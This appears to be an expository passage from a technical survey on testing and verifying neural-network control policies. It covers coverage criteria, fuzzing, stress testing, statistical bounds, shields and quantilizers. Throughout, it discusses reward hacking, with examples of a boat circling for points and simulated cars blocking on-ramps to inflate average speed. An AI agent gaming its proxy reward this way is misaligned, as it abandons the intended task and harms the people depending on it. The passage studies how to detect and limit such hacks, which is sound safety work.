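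*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) turns this into a general algorithm. From each region, it switches one neuron at a time and uses linear programming to check whether any input has the resulting pattern. It adds each new region to a queue and continues until the queue is empty. In a deep network, switching an early neuron changes the conditions for all the later ones, so the algorithm works through the layers in order. The paper proves that it visits every region that overlaps the chosen set of inputs. Therefore, if path-by-path testing finishes and solves for the worst output on each path, it is a complete proof about a single decision.

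Systematic testing by execution paths works well when the set of inputs is small, because few neurons can switch on or off within it. If only 12 neurons can switch, there are at most $2^{12}=4{,}096$ activation patterns, however large the network is. In one illustration, a network with 20 hidden neurons has only 8 regions inside the box that the algorithm searches.

### How many paths there are

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow $2^{300}$ activation patterns, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Most of these can't occur, and a geometric argument gives a tighter bound on the number that can.

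A first-layer ReLU switches where a weighted sum of the inputs crosses zero. With two inputs this boundary is a line, with three it is a plane, and in general it is called a hyperplane. The paths through the layer correspond to the pieces into which the hyperplanes cut the input space. Let $r(n,d)$ be the largest number of pieces that $n$ hyperplanes can make in $d$ dimensions. The last hyperplane to be added is itself a space of $d-1$ dimensions, and the other $n-1$ cut it into at most $r(n-1,d-1)$ parts. Each part splits one existing piece in two, so

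$$r(n,d)=r(n-1,d)+r(n-1,d-1)=\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}.$$

Three lines in a plane make at most $1+3+3=7$ pieces, so at least one of the eight on-off patterns never occurs. For one layer of 50 ReLUs on the five inputs of ACAS Xu, the formula gives

$$1+50+1{,}225+19{,}600+230{,}300+2{,}118{,}760=2{,}369{,}936.$$

Within each piece, the next layer's inputs are affine functions of the same five numbers, so the layer can divide the piece into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones. An ACAS Xu network has six such layers, which gives a bound of about $1.8\times10^{38}$ pieces. This is far below $2^{300}$ but still too many to enumerate.

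Longer runs are harder to test because the number of path sequences can grow exponentially. If a policy has at most $R$ paths, a run of $T$ decisions has at most $R^T$ sequences of paths, before counting branches in the environment. A policy with a single layer of 50 ReLUs and five inputs could have up to $3\times10^{127}$ sequences in 20 decisions.

These are upper bounds, and the real number can be tiny. The boat in the channel, whose policy halves its distance from the centre at every step, has one path for each side. Ten steps allow $2^{10}=1{,}024$ sequences, but only two occur (leaving aside a boat exactly in the centre), because the boat never changes sides. Other loops do reach the bound. On the interval from 0 to 1, the rule

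$$x_{t+1}=2\max(0,x_t)-4\max(0,x_t-0.5)$$

stretches each half of the interval over the whole of it at every step, so all 1,024 sequences occur.

The regions therefore have to be counted in actual networks, and *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that this is hard. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (2023) cites a count on the order of $10^7$ regions for a network that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels and has 22 hidden neurons. The count took a server tens of hours. The figure must be rounded up, since 22 ReLUs have at most 4.2 million patterns, but it suggests that a large share of the possible patterns occurred.

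With fewer inputs, the typical number is much lower than the maximum. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite a result by Hanin and Rolnick that the average number of regions in a newly initialised network is bounded by the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, whatever the depth. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for an ACAS Xu network would be $300^5$, or 2.4 trillion. A single processor checking one path per millisecond would need 77 years to check that many. Branch and bound can be much faster because it rules out many paths at once.

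Cohan and colleagues also counted the regions that trained policies pass through. They trained policies with 32 to 192 neurons on four simulated walking and swimming tasks, then computed exactly where the straight line between each pair of successive states crosses from one region to the next. The density of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of neurons, and depth added little. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, training raised the number of crossings along the final policy's trajectory by only about 50 percent. Training mostly didn't create the many small regions that Cohan and colleagues had thought might form where the agent spends its time and give it finer control. A policy may therefore use few of its paths in a normal run, but a tester can't ignore the others, since a gust of wind may push the agent into them.

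### Networks without branches

For some networks, path coverage is trivially easy to achieve and almost worthless. Many policies use the smooth function $\tanh$ instead of the ReLU. A program that computes such a network contains no "if" that depends on the input, so it has a single path, and one test covers it. Consider

$$y=\tanh(1000(x-0.50))-\tanh(1000(x-0.51)).$$

The output is close to 2 for most $x$ between 0.50 and 0.51, and close to 0 almost everywhere else. If 2 means "full throttle", a test at $x=0.2$ achieves complete path coverage without revealing that the throttle ever opens.

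Gopinath and colleagues note that even a ReLU network is usually implemented without branches. It has "paths" only when a tester treats each neuron as an "if" statement. *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced a popular testing tool of the same name, found that ten randomly chosen inputs could execute every line of a network's code while activating fewer than 34 percent of its neurons.

Even when neurons are treated as branches, each path still contains a continuum of inputs, so a tester can mark a path as covered after one correct result and miss errors elsewhere on it. DeepCheck demonstrates this with a digit classifier. It takes an image that the network labels correctly and searches for another that follows the same path but gets a different label. For one image of a 3, changing a single pixel to black made the network label it an 8. The tool also tried 741 pairs of pixels and found 93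 that it could change to get a wrong label.

Finding such inputs takes a lot of computation even on one path. Gopinath and colleagues report that building one path condition in the straightforward way can take a long time, and that a condition with a single unknown pixel can strain a modern solver. They had to simplify the conditions first, even though the network had only 10 neurons in each layer after the input.

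### DeepConcolic and coverage criteria

Testers can't cover every path, so they choose a smaller set of goals. The percentage of these goals that a set of tests meets is its coverage. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepConcolic, a tool that generates tests to meet such goals.

The simplest criterion, neuron coverage, requires each ReLU to be on in at least one test. It is very weak, since in the toy steering rule the single test $x=1.5$ switches on both ReLUs and achieves 100 percent while covering only one of three paths. Sign-sign coverage is stricter. It adapts MC/DC, a criterion that aviation and automotive safety standards require for conventional software, according to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021). For a network with six layers of 50 ReLUs, neuron coverage sets 300 goals and sign-sign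 coverage sets 12,500, one for each pair of neurons in neighbouring hidden layers.

To switch on a particular neuron, DeepConcolic first runs the tests it already has and picks the one that comes closest to doing so. It then uses linear programming to find the nearest input that reverses the target neuron's state but keeps the on-off pattern of all earlier layers. If there is none, it tries another test or gives up after a set amount of computation. If it finds one, it compares the network's label for the new input with the label of the closest image whose correct label is known. The test counts as a failure if the two differ.

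Starting from a single image, DeepConcolic reached 97.6 percent neuron coverage on a network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 85.0 percent on one for small photographs (CIFAR-10). DeepXplore reached 81 to 83 percent on MNIST and 78 to 83 percent on CIFAR-10. It finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a time limit of 12 hours. The next table gives the share of tests that exposed a failure when each pixel could change by up to 0.3.

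| Criterion | What the tests have to include | Failures, MNIST | Failures, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | For each ReLU, a test that switches it on | 13.93% | 0.79% |
| Sign-sign coverage | For each pair in neighbouring layers, two tests between which both switch while the rest of the first neuron's layer stays the same | 0.02% | 0.36% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Tests that push each neuron above and below set bounds | 0.20% | 7.71% |

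The strictest criterion had the lowest failure rate on both networks. The rows aren't fully comparable, because the tests for the last two criteria started from 1,000 images and targeted only some of the neurons. But the results don't suggest that harder goals lead to more failures.

DeepConcolic did better when its goal was closer to an actual fault. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues looked for pairs of similar images with the highest ratio of the difference in the network's values to the difference between the images. For one digit, the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, while DeepConcolic found a pair with a ratio of 10.38. Directed search can therefore find cases that random testing would almost never reach, if it has a good measure of what to look for.

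### Whether coverage predicts faults

Coverage would be useful to someone deploying a policy if test sets with higher coverage also found more faults. The early papers assumed this by analogy with ordinary software. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on the subject and discusses 19 empirical studies that examined such assumptions.

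Most results for neuron coverage and similar criteria are negative. Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage and errors on natural inputs. They concluded that high-coverage tests found errors mostly because their generators were built to produce adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network. Yang and colleagues found that methods that ignore coverage and follow the network's gradient towards a wrong answer detect more errors than coverage-driven ones. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage scores with the number of faults in selected sets of tests and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), ordinary test images scored higher than adversarial ones on neuron coverage and three other criteria, although every successful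 adversarial image exposes an error.

Some studies did find a connection between coverage and errors. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found a significant positive correlation between the share of "critical pathways" that tests cover and the share of tests that fail in every model it tested. A method for locating faults selects these pathways, so the result doesn't carry over to covering neurons in general. Guo and colleagues describe two studies in which surprise coverage, which measures how far a network's internal values depart from those in training, tracked errors better than neuron coverage did. However, *Black-Box Testing* found no significant correlation between faults and one version of surprise coverage on any of its datasets. Zhou and colleagues found in 2025 that some criteria correlate with errors, but the correlations change with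 the dataset and the number of tests.

Newer criteria can also give odd scores. NLC, proposed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage*, scores tests by how widely neuron values vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower this score. Two tests that give a neuron the values 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding tests with values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers suggested ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues measured differences of up to 10.42 percent from order alone. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

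High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence that a policy is safe. Surprise coverage may help a tester decide which inputs to examine first, though the evidence conflicts. Nearly all of these studies concern image classifiers, and Guo and colleagues found little work on reinforcement learning. In one exception, Shi and colleagues found a negative correlation between coverage and an agent's reward. Coverage would probably be a bad guide to hacks like the one in CoastRunners, because a boat that repeats the same circle uses the same few network paths on every lap, so later laps add no coverage.

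### Searching over trajectories

For an agent, a test input is a situation, which includes the starting state and any disturbances during the run. If the wind can push a boat left, push it right or stay calm at each step, a 20-step run has $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible wind sequences. Trajectory search treats the policy as a fixed part of the simulator and uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next situation.

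Fuzzing makes small random changes to situations that have already given interesting results. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) applies it to agents. The tool changes the starting state and keeps the change if the agent then earns less reward or goes through an unfamiliar sequence of states. It counts a crash or another dangerous state as a failure. In 12 hours per model, it found more than 80 crashing sequences for each model tested, and the models included driving agents and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. But when Mazouni and colleagues repeated and extended the experiments two years later, the tool found more faults in most cases without the preference for unfamiliar sequences.

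The number of crashes can also exaggerate how much a search has found, because 80 crashes may have one cause. Guo and colleagues describe a study in which test generators for neural networks produced many redundant errors from a limited set of changes.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to find near-collisions in simulations of ACAS X, the family of systems to which ACAS Xu belongs. It trains or runs a second decision-maker that chooses the disturbances $w_t$ and tries to maximise

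$$\sum_t \log p(w_t)\quad\text{over runs that end in a failure},$$

where $p(w_t)$ is the probability of each disturbance. Three gusts that each have a probability of 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.001, so the search prefers a crash that needs only those gusts to one that needs a single gust with a probability of 0.0001. While it hasn't found a failure, it typically gets a smaller penalty for runs that come closer to one.

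This second decision-maker also optimises a reward, and it can meet the written goal in an unhelpful way. Corso and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find crashes no driver could have avoided and to rediscover the same kind of failure. When they added information about driving to the search, it found a wider range of useful failures.

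*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler and colleagues, 2022) gives the tester an independent standard. Its method searches for a sequence of actions that completes the task and records the states where the search ran into danger and had to backtrack. It then places the trained agent near those states to see whether it escapes. Tappler and colleagues applied this to Super Mario Bros. In a boat race, such a sequence would also prove that the boat could finish from a given state, so if it circled from there, the reason could not be that finishing was impossible.

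### What a failure proves and how to recognise a hack

If a search finds a crash, a tester can replay it with the same starting state, disturbances and random choices. A successful replay proves that this policy can fail in this simulator. The failure is real if the simulator is accurate for the states along that one trajectory, which is much easier to check than the accuracy of a whole environment model. A crash that depends on passing through a wall may reveal only a bug in the simulator.

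If a directed search finds no failures, the policy may still fail in situations the search didn't test. The result also doesn't bound the failure rate, because a directed search doesn't sample its runs at random.

Each of these methods also needs a test oracle, a rule that decides whether a run has failed. DeepConcolic's oracle checks only robustness, and a policy that drives a boat in circles to collect reward can also be robust. DeepXplore does not need correct answers because it looks for inputs on which several networks disagree, but it would miss a hack that all the compared policies learned from the same flawed reward.

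The reward can't serve as the test oracle for reward hacking, because the gridworld boat that steps back and forth on one tile would pass. MDPFuzz would even tend to move away from such behaviour, since its search favours situations in which the agent gets less reward, and a successful hack gets a lot. A test that requires 80 tiles of net progress catches the boat in a single run, without any search.

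Search is useful when the hack is rare. Suppose a boat normally finishes the race, but starts circling if another boat pushes it into the lagoon. Ordinary test runs might never include that push. If designers have a second score for progress, they can search for situations where the agent earns many points but makes little progress. If they can't write such a score, people can still watch the runs with the highest rewards, but they can check only as many as they have time to watch.

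## Random sampling and probabilistic guarantees

Testers who draw runs at random, instead of searching for failures, can put a limit on how often a policy fails. Suppose each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is so high that this chance is below 5 percent, a test without failures would be a surprising result. After $n$ runs without a failure, testers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that

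$$p \le 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of paths through it, so the method works for policies that no verification tool can handle.

If a policy completes 3,000 randomly sampled runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about one in 1,000. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. Testers would need about 3 billion runs without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a policy fails at most once in a billion runs. That would take 5,700 years at one minute per run, or 35 days in a simulator that completes 1,000 runs per second.

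Multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2018, can estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer runs. It breaks the path to failure into stages and restarts many runs from each stage reached. If a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next, a failure nine stages away has a probability of one in a billion. But testers need a measure of how close a run is to failure, and an exploit may give no sign before it happens.

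The 95 percent confidence applies to one policy, chosen before the test. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that each fail once in 1,000 runs on average, and tests each of them 3,000 times. The chance that at least one policy has no failures is 64 percent. If the team reports only that policy's test, the result is weak evidence for the bound.

Sampling doesn't need a formal definition of failure, as a proof does, because people can watch the sampled runs and mark the hacks they recognise. If they miss half of the hacks, the upper bound on the hack rate doubles, so 3,000 runs that look clean give a bound of one in 500.

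### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking samples trajectories at random. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes how a program simulates a model of the environment, checks each run against a property, and estimates how often the property holds, with a bound on the error. In deep statistical model checking, which Gros and colleagues proposed in 2022, the neural policy chooses the actions and the program treats it as a black box. The property can be a temporal formula with a time limit.

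If some runs do fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs that is enough to estimate the failure rate to within $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An estimate within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 runs.

Sampling whole trajectories matters because the error rate on single decisions can be misleading. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses ice with holes in it. A learned policy might match an expert in every state except one, where it steps towards a hole. If there are 100 states, the policy agrees with the expert in 99 percent of them, but it may still fail in most games if every route passes through the remaining state.

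The estimate assumes that starting states, disturbances and transitions are as likely in simulation as in reality. Suppose a boat fails in 5 percent of stormy races and never in calm weather. If 1 percent of simulated races are stormy, the simulated failure rate is 0.05 percent. If 10 percent of real races are stormy, the real rate is 0.5 percent, and running more simulations won't reveal the difference.

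### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose an engineer records 99 runs, measures how far the boat strayed from its predicted course in each, and takes the 95th smallest error as the bound. If the next run comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of falling in the first 95 places, which puts it within the bound.

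The guarantee assumes that the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption, but *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) warns that real-world distribution shifts can violate it.

The 95 percent is also an average over possible sets of 99 runs. For about one set in 20, fewer than 91 percent of future runs stay within the bound. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) therefore uses a stronger guarantee, which holds with a stated confidence for the particular set of runs the engineer collected. If the engineer takes the largest of the $n$ errors as the bound, the $3/n$ rule applies again, and with 95 percent confidence at most about $3/n$ of future runs exceed the bound.

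Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a distribution shift if the engineer knows how much more or less likely each situation has become. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes methods for data that keep changing, but these guarantee coverage only over the long term, not at each step. A robot with such a guarantee could be right 95 percent of the time and still make all its errors in the most dangerous moments.

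*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) deals with shifts that the policy itself causes. Its method divides the states into small regions, assumes that prediction errors change little within each region, and widens the bounds to allow for that change. A simulator bug that opens a wall at one spot would break this assumption.

### Finding the unsafe inputs

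Sampling can also help find which inputs lead to a bad decision. A verification tool normally returns one counterexample, which could be an isolated point or part of a large region. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the share of allowed inputs that break the property.

The exact method uses a verification tool to check whether a box of inputs contains any input that violates the property and any that satisfies it. If the box contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. Otherwise, the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For a toy network with two inputs, on a grid with steps of 0.01, the method found that 8,951 of 10,201 points (87.7 percent) violated the property.

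Counting violations is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. The proof builds on the 3-SAT network described earlier. When its inputs are restricted to 0 or 1, each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violations also counts the solutions. Listing all the unsafe regions is at least as hard, because the list gives the count. Even a rough count is hard to guarantee. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) notes that no fast deterministic method can always get within a constant factor of the true number unless P = NP. Such a method could distinguish no violations from one or more, which is enough to solve 3-SAT.

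The exact method took more than three hours on networks with 64 ReLUs and two inputs. With five inputs, it didn't finish in 24 hours. The group's sampling method, CountingProVe, repeatedly splits the input space so that about half of the sampled violations lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. When the remaining box is small enough, it computes the exact count there and scales it back up. For a network whose true violation rate was 20.78 percent, CountingProVe returned a range of 19.7 to 22.6 percent after 42 minutes, and each end of the range holds with 99 percent confidence.

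However, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 12,000 random inputs would give a range 3 percentage points wide at the same confidence, and a network this small can process them almost instantly. The hardness results concern exact counts and very small regions. Plain sampling is enough to estimate the rate of a common violation, though it doesn't map where the violations are.

RF-ProVe, from Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, produces such a map. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees to separate those with a given output from the rest. Each tree divides the inputs into boxes. RF-ProVe then draws new samples from the promising boxes and discards any box in which a sample has the wrong output. To show that at least a fraction $R$ of a box has the right output, with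 confidence $1-\delta$, it needs

$$n=\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln R}$$

samples without an exception. This is the bound for clean runs in another form. With $R=0.995$ and $\delta=0.001$, $n$ is 1,379. Without the new samples, the error on the LunarLander task rose from 0.3 to 3.54 percent.

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares RF-ProVe with three other methods. Each cell in the table gives the share of the region found, the share of the reported region that is wrong, and the time taken. VCAS is a set of networks for vertical collision avoidance.

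| Task | Exact enumeration | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 100%, 0%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 90.48%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole | Not run | 75.5%, 0%, 32.4 s | 76.47%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | Not run | 75.1%, 0%, 85.4 s | 76.51%, 0.5%, 12.2 s | 75.63%, 0.3%, 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | Not run | 78.7%, 0%, 656 s | 85.02%, 0.3%, 260 s | 90.08%, 0.3%, 66 s |

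PREMAP has no errors because it reports only regions it has proved. ε-ProVe samples each box and splits it if the results are mixed. It was faster than RF-ProVe on CartPole and LunarLander, but it needed 440 boxes for LunarLander, compared with 42 for RF-ProVe. The target was 75 percent on CartPole and LunarLander, and 90 percent on VCAS and Dubin's rejoin, where an aircraft has to return to its formation. Only RF-ProVe reached the target on Dubin's rejoin.

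The survey calls these regions unsafe, but in the original experiments they are the inputs for which the network prefers a particular action. The results therefore compare the methods' speed and don't measure the policies' safety.

RF-ProVe's guarantees are also weaker in practice than they look. The 99.9 percent confidence applies to each box separately, and extending it to 1,024 boxes jointly would take about twice as many samples per box. A theorem guarantees that RF-ProVe finds most of the region, but for CartPole's four inputs and the settings used, that guarantee requires over a billion training samples, and the experiment used 20,000. The coverage figures in the table are estimates from 10,000 further samples. If a region is unsafe, 90 percent coverage leaves a tenth of it unmapped, and that tenth could include a small, isolated exploit.

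### Probabilistic bound propagation

Sampling can also tighten the ranges that deterministic bound propagation computes for the input to each ReLU. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which replaces each range with the smallest and largest values seen on random inputs, then applies linear relaxation as usual.

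For a toy network whose true output lies between −33 and 18.89, ordinary linear relaxation gave a range of −42 to 24.3. With 10,000 samples, PT-LiRPA narrowed this to −34.4 to 24.23.

PT-LiRPA's first guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence, the bounds hold for at least a fraction $R$ of the inputs. With $R=0.999$, the bounds may be wrong for up to one input in 1,000, and the guarantee doesn't limit the size of the error.

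A second version widens each range by a margin calculated from the gaps between the most extreme samples. If the margin at each end of a range is too small with probability at most $p$, the bounds for a network with $m$ neurons hold for all inputs with confidence at least $1-2mp$. This relies on extreme value theory, which assumes values near the maximum follow a regular pattern. If the true maximum lies in a narrow spike that no sample hit, the gaps between the samples don't reflect it. Even in the toy network, applying the margin directly to the sampled outputs gave an upper limit of 18.83, slightly below the true maximum. The final PT-LiRPA bounds were still correct because linear relaxation added enough slack.

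On a benchmark of 24 image-classification properties, α,β-CROWN left six undecided. With PT-LiRPA added, it decided all 24 and took 426 seconds instead of 1,430. The stated confidence was at least 99 percent, but the tool splits problems into subproblems and samples again for each one, and the formula $1-2mp$ covers only one round of sampling. The answers are useful evidence about properties that the verifier can't otherwise decide, but a positive answer is not a proof.

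Most of these methods sample inputs uniformly from a box. The policy may visit some parts of that box constantly and others never, so a 2 percent violation rate doesn't mean that 2 percent of the policy's decisions in use are wrong.

### What further training does to an estimate

Marzari and colleagues point out in their survey that a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters. Further training therefore changes the distribution being sampled, so an estimate for the old policy doesn't carry over to the new one. This is the main weakness of sampling for reward hacking, because training favours whatever earns more reward.

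Suppose a policy steering a boat finds a high-reward exploit by chance in one run out of 10,000. A test of 3,000 runs has a 74 percent chance of missing it, in which case the testers correctly report a failure rate below one in 1,000. Training then continues for another million runs. Even if the policy didn't change, it would find the exploit about 100 times. But the policy does change during training, and the high reward makes the exploit more likely each time the policy finds it.

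In a simple model, each training update multiplies the odds of the exploit by 1.1. The odds start at about 0.0001, so after $k$ updates they are $0.0001\times1.1^k$. The exploit then appears in about 1.2 percent of runs after 50 updates, in half of them after 97, and in 99 percent after 145. Real training is less regular and may never find the exploit. The original test result was correct, but it did not predict this increase.

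An old estimate can still bound the failure rate if the policy has changed little enough. If no trajectory has become more than $K$ times as likely, the failure rate can't have grown by more than a factor of $K$. Suppose training raises the probability of any action by at most 1 percent of its previous value. For a 100-step episode, $K$ is $1.01^{100}\approx2.7$, so a bound of one in 1,000 becomes 2.7 in 1,000. For a 1,000-step episode, $K$ is about 21,000 and the bound is useless. If the policy is deterministic, changing one action can make a previously impossible trajectory possible, in which case no finite $K$ exists.

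Testers can instead draw new runs at regular intervals during training. In the example, 3,000 new runs after 50 updates would contain about 35 hacks. Testers would notice them at once if they measured the boat's progress and not its proxy reward.

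## Guarantees from restricting the policy

New test runs during training can catch a hack after it appears but don't prevent it. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy is hackable if training can reach every policy, so a cleverer proxy can't fix the problem. Designers who want a guarantee therefore have to restrict which policies training can reach or how far it optimises. These restrictions rarely make the proxy unhackable in the strict sense, but they can limit how much a hack reduces the true reward.

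### How a shield works

A shield checks each action the network chooses and replaces any that would break a stated rule. Building a shield requires a model of the environment, a rule, and the set of states from which some choice of actions can satisfy the rule indefinitely.

A car drives towards a wall on a track divided into cells, and it must never hit the wall. At each step it can lower its speed by 1, hold it or raise it by 1, and then it moves as many cells as its new speed. To find the set of safe states, a program starts with every state in which the car hasn't crashed and removes those where every action leads to a crash. For example, at speed 3 and one cell from the wall, the car moves two cells even if it brakes, so it crashes. The program then removes states from which every action leads to a crash or to a state it has already removed. At speed 3 and two cells away, braking leaves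 the car at the wall with speed 2, which the first round removed. The program repeats this until there is nothing more to remove. At speed 3, only the states at least three cells from the wall remain.

Suppose the car has speed 2, is four cells away, and the network selects "accelerate". The car would then be at speed 3 and one cell away, which is outside the set, so the shield holds the speed instead. A shield that checked only the next step would have allowed the acceleration, because the crash comes a step later. From every state in the set, at least one action keeps the car inside it, so the shield always has a permitted action. This is the same idea as the third condition for a barrier certificate, except that the shield picks the action. If the environment can respond in several ways, the action must keep the car inside the set under every response.

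The guarantee holds for any network weights, including those of an untrained network and those produced by further training, as long as the shield stays in place and the environment model is accurate.

### Shielding only where a proof fails

The main drawback of shielding is the computation it requires, because an ordinary shield has to check every decision. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by switching the shield off wherever they could prove the network safe. They used two navigation tasks, Particle World, where an agent moves to a target in two dimensions while avoiding obstacles, and Mapless Navigation, where a robot has to find its target using only its own sensors.

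More than 250 agents were trained on each task, and the best five were selected. In Particle World, these five reached the target in 91 to 97 percent of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials. A verification tool still found inputs on which each of them behaves unsafely. The two results are consistent, since 100 runs without a collision only show that the collision rate is below about 3 percent. In a later measurement without a shield, the collision rates were 0.21 to 0.62 percent. With the shield there were no collisions, and it replaced 5 to 11 percent of the actions. The shield also made the computation take 31 to 40 times as long, mostly because it checked actions that were already safe.

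Corsi and colleagues then divided the inputs into regions with ε-ProVe, the sampling method described earlier, and used Marabou to check each region that looked safe. If Marabou found a counterexample, they added the region to the unsafe list. One agent could have about 60,000 unsafe regions, and looking up the current input in such a long list would itself slow the agent down, so the method merges neighbouring regions into larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, but this only means the shield is sometimes on when it doesn't need to be.

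In Particle World, the shield was now active for 29 to 45 percent of decisions, and the slowdown fell to between 13 and 22 times. The proofs took about two hours per policy. In Mapless Navigation, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. However, Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step for this task to save time, so its guarantee is only probabilistic.

The proofs that allow an engineer to switch off the shield apply to only one set of weights, so the engineer has to repeat them after further training. This limitation matters for reward hacking, and a full shield doesn't have it.

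### What a collision rule permits

A shield enforces only its own rule. In the traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers, and average speed is the proxy for short commutes. Cars trained on this proxy learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway clear but left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The true reward was about 25 times worse than under a policy modelled on human driving.

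A made-up example shows how blocking the ramp can raise the average speed. Suppose 90 cars are on the highway, 10 are waiting to join, and letting them in slows all 100 to 20 metres per second. If the ramp stays blocked, the 90 drive at 30 and the 10 stand still, so the average speed is 27. A shield against collisions would allow this, because a car that stays stopped on a ramp hits nothing. The shield might replace a few actions on the way to the ramp, but the cars could still block the ramp.

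Removing the forbidden actions leaves a smaller decision process, and the theorem on hackability still applies to it if the policy has enough choice left. Singha (2026) makes the general point in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy all of its safety constraints and still hack its reward.

A rule that every car on a ramp joins the highway within two minutes would stop this hack. But someone has to think of the rule, and Laidlaw and colleagues object that such constraints only move the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints. No proof can show that the rule forbids everything it should. The shield may also reduce performance, because Corsi and colleagues guarantee that the replacement action is safe but not that it is the best safe action.

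### Quantilizers

If nobody can list the bad actions, designers can limit how strongly the agent optimises. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one method, the quantilizer, in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her example of the problem is an agent told to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those that people take, ranks the actions by proxy reward, and draws at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q=1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches ordinary maximisation.

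Drawing from the top fraction $q$ makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $p(a)$ is the base probability of action $a$, $p_q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer and $c(a)\ge 0$ its cost, then

$$\sum_a p_q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

The designer doesn't need to know which actions are costly, only that they cost little on average under the base distribution.

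Suppose the base distribution consists of recorded human boat races, and in one race out of 1,000 the player circles in the lagoon for points. If circling has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost under the base distribution is 0.001. With $q=0.01$, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most $0.001/0.01=0.1$. It reaches this bound if the circling races have the highest scores, because they then make up a tenth of the top 1 percent. The quantilizer would then circle in a tenth of its races on average, while a maximiser would circle in all of them.

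No other method with the same guarantee as a quantilizer gets a higher expected proxy reward. If a method made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the guarantee would fail when only that action is costly. A quantilizer maximizes expected proxy reward within this limit by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows. A simpler method draws $N$ actions from the base distribution and takes the highest-scoring one. This makes each action at most $N$ times as likely, so the best of 100 has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with $q=0.01$.

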